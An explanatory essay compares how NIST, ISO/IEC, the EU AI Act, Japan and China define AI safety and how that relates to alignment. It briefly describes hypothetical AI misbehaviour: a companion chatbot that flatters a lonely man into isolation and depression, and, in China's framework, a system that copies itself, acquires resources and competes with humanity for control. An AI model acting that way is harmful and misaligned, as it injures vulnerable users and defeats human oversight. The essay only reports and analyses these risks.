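# How AI safety is defined in standards and guidelines, and how it relates to alignment

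## What are safety standards for AI, and what is alignment?

Safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are published documents that set common definitions, requirements and methods for keeping AI systems from doing harm. Engineers wrote such standards for boilers, cars and kitchen appliances long before anyone wrote them for AI, and the committees writing AI standards have kept much of the older vocabulary. Alignment, a term from AI research, means that an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. In everyday conversation, people tend to use "safe" and "aligned" interchangeably. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) complained that people who build AI also confuse the two.

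### Standards, guidelines, laws and company policies

A standard in the strict sense is a voluntary document that a recognised body produces by agreement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". It names three international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union. ISO and IEC are federations of national standards bodies and work through committees and ballots. Their joint *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51, gives drafters of other standards guidance on how to write about safety. Such a guide needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. CEN and CENELEC do the corresponding work in Europe.

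These committees can reach consensus without unanimous agreement. According to *You Can Help*, by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), every contributor has a right to be heard, and the others must consider their views.

A guideline is published advice that readers are free to ignore. A government agency can issue one on its own authority. The best-known guideline for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), version 1.0, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) notes that NIST is a non-regulatory agency inside the Department of Commerce. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law. NIST then issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts (NIST, *Executive Summary*, 2023).

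Governments can revise their own guidelines. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, and NIST is still working on the revision. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to ask the Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure. One reason they gave was that companies had already invested heavily in using it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026).

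In autumn 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers train and test AI models, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Recent US documents use the phrase "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order required agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and it doesn't imply any particular level of ability.

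Laws are binding, and a court or regulator can enforce them. The least binding rules are the policies that AI developers write for themselves. Such a policy might state what tests the company will run on a model before release and what results would make it hold the model back. The company can change its policy at any time, and outsiders can enforce it only where a law or contract lets them.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

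In the United States, walk-behind power lawn mowers are covered by a voluntary industry standard, ANSI/OPEI B71.1-2017, and a legally binding federal safety rule, both listed in CPSC's *Mowers*. A manufacturer that ignores the voluntary standard still risks a recall, because the Commission may treat the failure as evidence of a substantial hazard. CPSC's *Search for Voluntary Standards* states that a firm that meets the standard must still report dangerous products and obey every other rule.

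The European Union has a formal procedure for giving voluntary standards legal effect, and its general law on AI, the AI Act, depends on it. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard and sets a deadline. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 of the Act then gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming their products meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies don't have to use the standard, but those that don't must show for themselves that their products meet those requirements.

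To save time, CEN and CENELEC may skip the final vote on an AI standard if the earlier round of consultation goes well, and leave comments from that round for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. One early standard from the programme is EN 18286, on quality management. According to the Estonian standards body EVS, it gives providers of high-risk systems a clearer way to show that they meet Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists its adoption date as 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as 14 October 2026. Those dates don't settle the standard's legal effect, because the Commission reviews it after publication, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains,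 and the presumption of conformity applies only once the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

Voluntary guidance can also become binding through contracts. In February 2026 a partnership under the US Treasury finished a version of NIST's framework for banks and insurers, with 230 controls. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes it as non-mandatory. Under one of its controls, a firm sets criteria for choosing outside AI suppliers, including how it contracts with them. A small software company could therefore first encounter NIST's advice as a binding clause in a bank's contract.

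### Harm, hazard and risk

The lawn mower also illustrates the vocabulary of safety engineering. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A severed toe is a harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the spinning blade, even if nobody ever gets hurt. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the blade, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can pull back in time.

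In 1979 the CPSC estimated that mower blades caused 77,000 injuries a year in the United States, including about 7,300 amputated fingers and 2,600 amputated toes (*§ 1205.8 Findings*, 2013). It responded with a binding rule, *Requirements for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers, 16 C.F.R. Part 1205*. In outline, the blade must stop within three seconds after the operator lets go of the controls, a shield must keep the operator's foot out of the blade's path, and the mower must carry a warning label.

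Guide 51 puts such measures in order of priority. Designers should first try to remove the hazard from the machine itself, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings, because guards can fail and people skip instructions. Designers should also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Commission had anticipated such misuse in its mower rule. If letting go of the handle stops the engine and the owner has to pull a cord to restart it, the owner will be tempted to disable the safety control, so the original rule required a powered restart on mowers of that type.

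Tolerable risk is the level of risk accepted in a given context, and Guide 51 bases it on "the current values of society", so engineering estimates alone can't settle whether a risk is tolerable. For example, the Commission expected the blade-stopping requirements to add about $167 million to what buyers paid for a year's mowers and to save about $165 million a year in injury costs, not counting pain and suffering. On those figures, the benefits outweigh the costs only if preventing pain and suffering is also given weight. The Commission found the rule necessary, which suggests it did give that weight.

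Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are taken. The Commission expected its rule to prevent or lessen about 60,000 of the 77,000 injuries a year, leaving about 17,000 unaffected. CPSC's *Power Lawn Mowers* reports that walk-behind mowers still sent an average of 35,000 people a year to emergency rooms from 2013 to 2015. That figure covers every kind of injury from these mowers but leaves out people who never went to an emergency room, so it can't be compared with the 1979 estimate to judge how well the rule worked.

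ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, rather than freedom from all risk. A mower can therefore be safe in this sense and still cut off a toe. ISO and IEC are wary enough of the word "safety" that they advise drafters to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

The vocabulary carries over to AI fairly well. Khlaaf gives the example of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) whose output encodes bias that harms some groups more than others. The biased output is the hazard. To assess the risk, she rates the severity as "critical", since many people could suffer injury or serious errors, and puts the probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. Both values are illustrative and were not measured.

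AI safety differs from mower safety in the range of harms it covers and in who decides what level of risk is tolerable. The UK Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) already counts economic loss and mental and social effects as harm, and NIST adds damage to civil liberties, to groups and to society at large. The CPSC set the tolerable level of risk for every mower on the American market, but NIST declines to set one for AI. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) leaves the level to laws, to sector rules and, where neither exists, to each organisation. Two companies can therefore both follow the AI RMF faithfully and accept quite different levels of risk.

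### Models and systems, developers and deployers

How dangerous an AI model is depends on the system that uses it. A model is a trained program that takes an input and computes an output. A system is the model together with everything around it, including the instructions and data it receives, the filters on its output, the other software it can operate, and the screen where a person reads the result. Similarly, a small petrol engine can drive a mower or a water pump, and nobody could say how dangerous it is without knowing which. General-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, are used in many different systems. Article 40 of the EU AI Act lists high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models separately, with separate obligations.

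The developer makes the model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. One company may do both, but often they are separate, and each lacks information the other has. Suppose a hospital buys access to a general-purpose model and builds a tool that sorts incoming patients by urgency. The developer may never learn that the tool exists, and the hospital may not realise that its use carries risks the developer never considered. NIST specifically warns about the second problem. It says that everyone involved shares responsibility, but this leaves open who should do what.

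### Two ways of judging an AI system

Alignment research mostly starts from the model. Researchers ask what goals a model has learned in training, whether it behaves the same way when nobody is checking, and how to make its behaviour match what people intend (intent alignment) or what they value (value alignment).

A standards committee would instead ask who the same product could hurt, how badly and how often, and whether that is tolerable. A product can do what its owners want and still be unsafe. The old mowers cut grass, as their owners wanted, but thousands of those owners lost fingers. Khlaaf gives a closer example, the self-driving car. One requirement, which states the car's purpose, is that it move into the correct lane for its next turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if other drivers would then have to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a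 set limit. A car could meet the first requirement perfectly and cause a crash in doing so. Khlaaf concludes that good intentions in a specification never replace an assessment of the harm that may follow from carrying it out.

A misaligned model can also be part of a safe system. If a model with thoroughly bad goals only sorts one person's holiday photographs and is connected to nothing else, the risk is slight and most people would tolerate it. An alignment researcher would still call the model misaligned, and would have a practical reason to care, because somebody may later build the same model into a different system.

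People who write safety standards judge a system by the danger it creates, while alignment researchers judge a model by its goals, so a product can pass either test and fail the other. The question is at what point assessing danger is no longer enough and standards writers also need to know something about the model's goals.

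## What does NIST mean by a safe AI system?

The AI RMF covers safety in a few paragraphs in section 3.2, part of the chapter published online as NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). According to the section's opening, AI systems should "not under defined conditions, lead to a state in which human life ...".

NIST took this wording from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a short vocabulary titled *Trustworthiness*, which the ISO and IEC joint committee on information technology prepared. The vocabulary applies wherever people use IT. Its introduction mentions AI only as one of several developments that have made technology more complex, and the definition would apply equally well to railway signals or lift software.

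ISO/IEC TS 5723 adapted its definition of safety from an older standard on software development, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207:2017. The older standard defined safety as an "expectation that a system" will not endanger anything, whereas TS 5723 defines it as a "property of a system". If a crane's software contains a fault that will one day make it drop a load, the engineers may reasonably expect the crane to be safe, but under the newer wording it isn't.

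### The definition clause by clause

A claim of safety applies only under the "defined conditions". Suppose a delivery robot is harmless on dry pavements in daylight but dangerous on ice. If its maker has defined the conditions as the former, a crash on ice doesn't show that the robot was unsafe in NIST's sense. Neither NIST nor ISO/IEC says in the definition who sets the conditions or how wide they must be, so a maker could strengthen its claim to safety by excluding ice from the conditions without changing the robot. Guide 51 guards against this by telling designers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the definition that NIST borrowed doesn't mention it. NIST covers part of the gap outside section 3.2, under robustness, where it wants systems to "minimize potential harms to people" in unexpected settings too.

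Conditions are hardest to define for general-purpose models. While NIST was drafting the framework, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, sent comments written by its adviser Jared Brown. In *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Brown (2021) argued that such systems have no single use and that the public will think of uses their developers never imagined. Brown therefore asked NIST not to make risk assessment depend on knowing the use in advance. The final framework still tells organisations to balance its criteria according to the system's "context of use". That advice suits a delivery robot better than a chatbot that millions of people use for unrelated purposes.

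A system does not meet the definition if it leads to a dangerous state, even if nobody gets hurt. A driverless bus that runs a red light and clears the junction a second before a lorry arrives has endangered its passengers. The phrase "lead to" also covers systems that have no physical contact with people. For example, a program that calculates a drug dose ten times too high can endanger a patient's life, even though a nurse gives the injection.

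Taken literally, the definition would rule out almost every machine, since any car or kettle puts somebody in some danger. Readers have to decide how much danger counts as "endangered", because NIST gives no threshold, just as it declines to set a tolerable level of risk for AI.

Under section 3.2, a system is unsafe only if it endangers life, health, property or the environment. Life and health include those of bystanders as well as users. A fire in a warehouse with nobody inside counts as a danger to property, and an automated valve that releases sewage into a river counts as a danger to the environment. The list omits liberty, privacy and equal treatment. If a face-recognition system leads the police to arrest the wrong man, NIST would certainly call his loss of liberty a harm, but the system is unsafe under section 3.2 only if the arrest also endangers his life, health or property.

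### The other six characteristics

NIST lists safety as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems, and such failures fall under the other six. The table gives those six, each with an invented example of a failure that endangers nobody.

| Characteristic | What NIST places under it | An invented failure |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence that the system meets the requirements of its intended use; accuracy; steady performance over time and in varied circumstances | A translation app garbles restaurant menus |
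| Secure and resilient | Protection against tampering with training data, theft of models and other attacks; recovery from unexpected events | A competitor steals a model that writes advertising slogans |
| Accountable and transparent | Information for the people who deal with the system; responsibility for its outcomes | A shop's customers never learn that they are chatting with a program |
| Explainable and interpretable | How the system reached a decision, and what the decision means to the user | A lender can't tell an applicant why its program refused a loan |
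| Privacy-enhanced | Freedom from intrusion, limits on observation, consent to disclosure | A program works out from a customer's shopping that she is pregnant |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Equality and equity; bias that comes from institutions, from data and calculation, or from human thinking | A museum's ticketing assistant works equally well for men and women but not for blind visitors |

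One event can belong in several rows. If a thief takes control of a moving car through its software, for example, that is both a security failure and a safety failure. ISO/IEC define security as resistance to deliberate, unauthorised acts meant to harm or damage a system. Safety differs in that it protects people, their property and their surroundings from the system. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, a news report on a NIST workshop, notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect outputs, unsafe decisions or unintended actions.

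NIST borrowed the definition of safety from TS 5723 but not its list of characteristics. The specification gives fifteen examples, from accountability to usability. It omits fairness and explainability but includes controllability, which means that a human or another outside agent can intervene in how the system works. NIST has no separate heading for controllability and covers the ability to intervene in its section on safety.

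A safe system can therefore be untrustworthy by NIST's standards, and NIST calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". The characteristics can also conflict. For example, NIST recommends real-time monitoring for safety, but a company may have to read private conversations to monitor a chatbot. NIST acknowledges that analysis can show how large such a conflict is without showing how to resolve it. The resolution depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants organisations to decide openly and be able to justify the result.

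### How NIST would make systems safer

NIST names four practices that improve safe operation:

- responsible design, development and deployment;
- clear information to deployers on how to use the system responsibly;
- responsible decisions by deployers and end users;
- explanations and documentation of risks, drawn from empirical evidence of incidents.

The first three items in this list depend on the word "responsible" or "responsibly", but section 3.2 doesn't explain what would count as irresponsible, so an auditor would struggle to fail anyone against them. The list also lacks Guide 51's order of priority, which puts warnings last. NIST gives information for deployers the same priority as design.

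NIST advises organisations to consider safety from the planning stage onwards. They should run rigorous simulations, test the system in settings like those where it will be used, and monitor it in real time. They should also be able to shut down, modify or intervene in systems that "deviate from intended or expected functionality". NIST points to transport and healthcare as models for this work, which the framework organises under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage).

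NIST defines safety only by whether a system endangers something. Its advice on shutting systems down also considers intentions, treating a departure from what people intended or expected as a reason to intervene, presumably because a system that has stopped behaving as expected may soon become dangerous. An alignment researcher would recognise this concern. But checking for such departures would miss a product that works exactly as intended and is dangerous anyway, as the old lawn mowers were.

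NIST also says that organisations should treat risks of death or serious injury as the most urgent and manage them most thoroughly. The definition covers both a fault that could kill a patient and one that could flood an empty cellar, but a company that finds both should start with the first.

### Three invented cases

A warehouse operator buys a robot that its maker has approved for aisles where people work under ordinary lighting. The robot's cameras fail to recognise a worker crouching to tie a shoelace, and it drives at her, but she jumps clear. The robot is clearly unsafe by NIST's definition, even though she escaped, because it put a person in danger while operating under the defined conditions. The risk also belongs in NIST's most urgent class, because the robot could hit a worker who reacts more slowly.

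Suppose a public library uses a program to recommend novels, and the program almost never suggests authors with foreign surnames. The program is unfair, but it is safe in NIST's sense because it doesn't endanger anyone's life, health or property, or the environment.

The disputed case is a companion chatbot that a lonely man talks to for five hours a night. It agrees with whatever he says, including his suspicion that his friends dislike him. After some months he has stopped seeing them and become depressed. The company's terms describe the product as entertainment for adults and warn people with mental health problems not to rely on it.

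Whether this counts as a breach depends partly on the meaning of "health", which TS 5723 doesn't define. Including mental health seems better than limiting the word to bodily health, because the framework's chapter on framing risk lists psychological safety alongside physical safety among the things that harm to a person can affect. Depression is also an illness by any ordinary medical standard.

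The company has better arguments. It can argue that the man was outside the defined conditions, because its terms included a warning for people like him. That defence is weak if he was well when he started, and weaker still if the company knew that many of its customers were lonely. It can also argue that the chatbot didn't lead to his depression, because lonely people sometimes become depressed without one. Nobody can settle that from one man's history, so an investigator would want to compare many users with similar people who never used the product. The definition sets no standard for how strong the causal evidence must be.

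If the man starts talking about suicide and the chatbot encourages him, his life is in danger. The risk then moves into NIST's most urgent class, regardless of how the argument over "health" is settled.

### Improbable and very severe risks

NIST's priority rule puts a fault that could kill one person in the same class as a fault that could kill a million. Brown had wanted the framework to pay particular attention to risks that are unlikely, very severe, long-term and spread across society.

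The first comes from small effects at a large scale. A driverless car might fail only in conditions that its developers found hard to anticipate in training. With enough cars on the road, those conditions will arise somewhere. Brown's other example was a recommendation algorithm that radicalises 0.1% of its users. A test on a few hundred people would probably not detect that, but an algorithm with 100 million users would radicalise 100,000 of them.

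Brown was also concerned that powerful general systems could become extremely unsafe or unpredictable if they were misaligned, meaning that their goals didn't match what people intended. Brown cited researchers who thought some such failures might endanger humanity's survival, and asked NIST to include catastrophic and existential risks in the framework and plan for them in proportion to their "expected impact", which is the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million people weighs as much as the certain death of 100.

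Nobody knows how likely such harm is. NIST had said in its request for comments that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be "sufficiently developed" for the first version of the framework, which it could update later. This alarmed Brown. Researchers often identify a problem before they can say how likely it is or how to fix it, and Brown thought it especially negligent to wait when the possible harm is irreversible. Brown thought NIST should at least use the framework to tell readers that a possible risk exists and needs research, much as the US Food and Drug Administration issues alerts about medicines while evidence is still coming in.

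The final text reflects some of this. In the executive summary, NIST recognises that some AI risks are unlikely, slow to appear, severe or spread across whole systems. That description is broad enough to include everything on Brown's list, though this doesn't show that the comments led to the wording. In the chapter on framing risk, NIST also advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present.

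The chapter on trustworthiness has no heading for misalignment. The executive summary mentions aligning people's decisions about AI systems with "intended aim and values", rather than aligning the systems themselves. Brown had also proposed adding generality (how wide a range of tasks a system can perform) and loyalty (whose goals and interests it serves) to the characteristics and principles of trustworthy AI. NIST adopted neither as a characteristic.

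The practice of documenting risks from "empirical evidence of incidents" is also poorly suited to Brown's worry. Such evidence works well for warehouse robots, whose near misses are common enough to study. But people can't use it to anticipate a catastrophe that has never happened unless smaller, similar incidents have occurred.

### The revision and the new names

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which is not an executive order, told NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Section 3.2 mentions none of these. The passage on fairness, which mentions equality and equity, looks more likely to change. NIST has posted a notice that "a revised version is in progress", but none seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the 2023 wording still stands.

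TS 5723 was also under review by ISO/IEC until 3 December 2025. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue still lists the specification as published and gives no outcome for the review. A change to the specification wouldn't automatically change NIST's definition, because NIST copied the words into its own document.

The Biden administration set up NIST's AI centre as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In 2026 NIST also dropped the word "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises on measurement, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The consortium's working groups still cover risks and impacts, and chemical and biological security, among other subjects.

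By autumn the centre had a third name, which ExecutiveGov gives as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST used the abbreviation on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for public comment on a draft.

The new vocabulary comes from Executive Order 14434, signed by President Trump on 29 September 2026 and published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order requires agencies to use the new name in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, a White House fact sheet says the name conveys "the true capabilities of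 the technologies being developed today".

AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. The order gives the term a much wider meaning, which would include a spam filter, because it adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans.

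The order changes no statutes and places no duties on private companies, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition of artificial intelligence. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and only Congress could enact it. A broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under laws that now refer to artificial intelligence.

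Agencies don't have to rewrite older documents, so the AI RMF can keep its name. NIST updated its general page on AI the day after the order. The page is now called *Super intelligence* (2017), but its menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". A revised framework would be a new document and would presumably have to say "SI". Mondaq warns of complications if federal terms come to differ from those in international standards. The definition of safety could stay the same, because ISO/IEC wrote it for any "system" without mentioning AI.

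## How do other standards and official guidelines define safety?

NIST defines safety by whether a system endangers people, property or the environment. Committees that write standards for machinery and consumer goods usually define it by how much risk people are willing to accept. They follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

We can compare the definitions by applying them to a hypothetical home-care robot that lifts frail people out of bed and chats with them while it works. One AI program controls its arms, and a language model handles the conversation.

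### Tolerable risk in Guide 51

A person the robot is holding a metre above the floor could fall. ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls this a hazardous situation, meaning any circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. A strict reader of NIST's definition could call the robot unsafe for this reason alone, because it has endangered the person in its arms. Under Guide 51, somebody still has to estimate how often the robot will drop people and how bad the injuries will be, and compare that risk with the level society accepts. If the risk is no higher than that level, the robot is safe, even though some patients will fall once enough robots are in use.

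ISO/IEC give no figure for the tolerable level of risk. They let drafters consider society's values, cost-effectiveness, and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. A maker can therefore argue that a further improvement would cost too much for the few injuries it prevents. NIST's definition, as worded, does not allow that argument.

The tolerable level of risk can also change. ISO/IEC tell drafters to review it when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable. If somebody invents a cheap sensor that prevents half of all falls, a robot without one could then count as unsafe, even though nobody has altered it.

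Either the committee drafting a standard assesses the risk and writes the result into the standard, or the manufacturer assesses it. The assessor identifies the likely users and looks for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal. Most users of a home-care robot would be "vulnerable consumers", ISO/IEC's term for people at greater risk because of their age, health or difficulty reading safety information.

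ISO/IEC use "safe" to mean protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The restriction to recognised hazards is awkward for AI, because a language model's testers may not recognise a hazard until a user encounters it.

One IEC definition combines a threshold with NIST's idea of a dangerous state. In an entry on electrical energy storage systems, the IEC says a system is in a safe state if no conditions can occur that might lead to intolerable risk. It adds that intolerable risk should be defined case by case.

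Other industries have quantified tolerable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, report that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of risk, recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. This is roughly the risk people already accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West find no comparable figure for AI that legislatures and the public have agreed on.

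Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a threshold in safety-critical work, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. For example, a robot that lifts patients might drop fewer people overall than human carers do, but drop everyone who wears a certain kind of nightdress. Comparing the robot's drop rate with the carers' still seems useful to a family choosing between them, but it can't replace an assessment of the robot's own hazards.

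### Functional safety

According to the *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, the word's meaning changes completely in the phrase "functional safety". Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on a control or protective system working correctly. In a robot arm, it includes a sensor that detects excessive force and a circuit that then stops the arm, but not padding or weak motors, which make the arm safer without any control system.

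The basic standard on the subject, IEC 61508, has four "safety integrity levels". For a protective function that rarely has to act, level 1 allows failures in up to one in ten of the times it is needed, while level 4 allows them in fewer than one in 10,000.

Suppose each robot's arm pushes too hard once a year, and the emergency stop fails once in 1,000 such events. One robot would injure somebody about once every 1,000 years, but 10,000 robots would injure about ten people a year. The engineers have to decide whether ten injuries a year are tolerable before they can say how reliable the stop must be.

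ISO/IEC applied these ideas to AI in a technical report, TR 5469 (2024), which covers three arrangements:

- AI inside a protective function, such as a camera program that notices a patient slipping and halts the lift;
- a conventional protective function around equipment that AI controls, such as a force limiter on the robot's arm;
- AI as a tool for designing protective functions, such as a program that helps to write the limiter's code.

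The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional-safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for Class III. A large neural network would be hard to place in Class I because engineers can't inspect its learned behaviour line by line, as they can ordinary code.

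Engineers can cap the force of the robot's arm with a conventional limiter without knowing anything about the goals of the program that moves it. The robot's conversation is harder to make safe. If the language model tells a patient to stop taking her heart tablets, no simple device can measure how dangerous that sentence is. The maker could add a filter, but one good enough to catch such advice would probably be another AI model, which could also fail.

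### The European Union and Japan

Under Article 1, the EU AI Act is meant to protect not only safety but also health and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. A program that screens job applicants and unfairly rejects women puts nobody in physical danger, but the Act still classifies recruitment as a high-risk use because an unfair program can violate people's rights.

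The EU AI Act defines risk in the same way as ISO/IEC Guide 51. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce each risk until they judge what remains to be "acceptable". The Act also bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. An acceptable level of risk is easier to imagine for injuries from falls, which engineers can count, than for violations of rights. A company can't easily justify any rate of unlawful discrimination to an applicant it rejected.

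The Act, as adopted in 2024, also uses the functional sense of safety. It defines a "safety component" partly as one that performs a safety function, which would include the camera program that halts the lift. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in 2024, uses "AI safety" more broadly. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024) describes AI safety as a state in which safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency are all maintained, with human-centred values as the basis. Safety in the narrow sense is therefore one element of AI safety. NIST treats most of the same qualities as separate characteristics of trustworthiness, so "AI safety" in the Japanese guide is close to what NIST calls "trustworthiness".

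The guide gives evaluators ten perspectives, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, robustness and data quality. Using these perspectives, the institute would want to know whether the robot understands regional accents equally well and what it does with the private conversations it hears. The guide offers questions and methods but sets no common pass mark.

### China's framework and its two kinds of control

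China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks. It was published in September 2025 by TC260, the committee behind many of China's technical AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. Both work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese authorities to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would.

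SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists three classes of risk. Inherent risks, such as flaws in an algorithm, come from the technology itself, and application risks come from its use. The new class, derivative risks, has no counterpart in Guide 51. It covers wider effects on society and the environment, including lost jobs, energy use and damage to education. If the home-care robot put thousands of carers out of work, this would count as a safety risk under the framework even if no patient fell.

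The framework has five grades of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious". Assessors choose a grade based on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme high-level and a bit bureaucratic. The framework's drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the new version of the framework also has more than thirty measures for the stages of a system's life, including a way to restore an earlier version of the system.

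In the framework, "loss of control" has two meanings, one of which concerns dangerous knowledge. According to an excerpt in China Daily (2025), models often learn from data that include the basic science of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which terrorists could exploit. One remedy in the framework is to keep such sensitive material out of the training data.

The other meaning concerns the AI system itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes a passage about a future system that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, acquires outside resources, copies itself and becomes self-aware. The system might then compete with humanity for control. The framework's remedies include giving humans authority over final decisions and, for extreme situations, "circuit breakers" and one-click controls.

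Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote the Tsinghua glossary entry, found no established definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese literature and proposed one. Under this definition, control is lost if a system fails to follow the objectives humans intended, or if humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene. Either condition is enough, which makes the definition very broad. A robot that misunderstands its owner and tidies the wrong room would count as a loss of control, even though anyone could switch it off. A robot that does exactly what its owner intended but has no working off switch would also count.

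### A Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *ānquán* can mean either safety or security. A national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, which took effect in November 2025, uses the word in its title. Its drafters translated the title into English as "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). They chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse.

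The standard covers more than either English translation suggests. It lists 31 risks in training data and generated content, beginning with violations of "socialist core values". These violations include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, as well as promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Other risks concern discrimination, trade secrets, privacy, physical and mental health, and inaccurate answers in services such as medical information.

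The standard sets numerical thresholds, which are rare in official definitions of AI safety. At least 90% of sampled model outputs must be free of all 31 risks. Companies may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". They need at least 2,000 test questions for generated content and must update them monthly. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not refuse, so a model can't pass by refusing all controversial questions.

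These percentages measure how often answers are acceptable, whereas risk in Guide 51 also depends on how severe the harm could be. A system that makes obscene jokes in nine of 100 answers passes the 90% test, and so does one that gives lethal medical advice in nine of 100. A separate rule does require medical services to have protective measures suited to their level of risk.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that such standards put the regime's political security first, though they also protect users. Its researcher Alex Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's cultural work, while Alibaba's model suggested a few. One question can't establish how the models generally behave. The test also took place before the standard came into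 force, so the answers may reflect earlier rules or the companies' own caution.

The order and content of the list are better evidence for Colville's argument. Sheehan and Singer also see control of political content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules, and they see Framework 2.0's attention to weapons and loss of control as an addition to that priority. A Chinese official and a foreign scientist could agree that *ānquán* includes keeping AI under human control but disagree about whether it includes preventing AI from discussing Taiwan.

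### The International AI Safety Report

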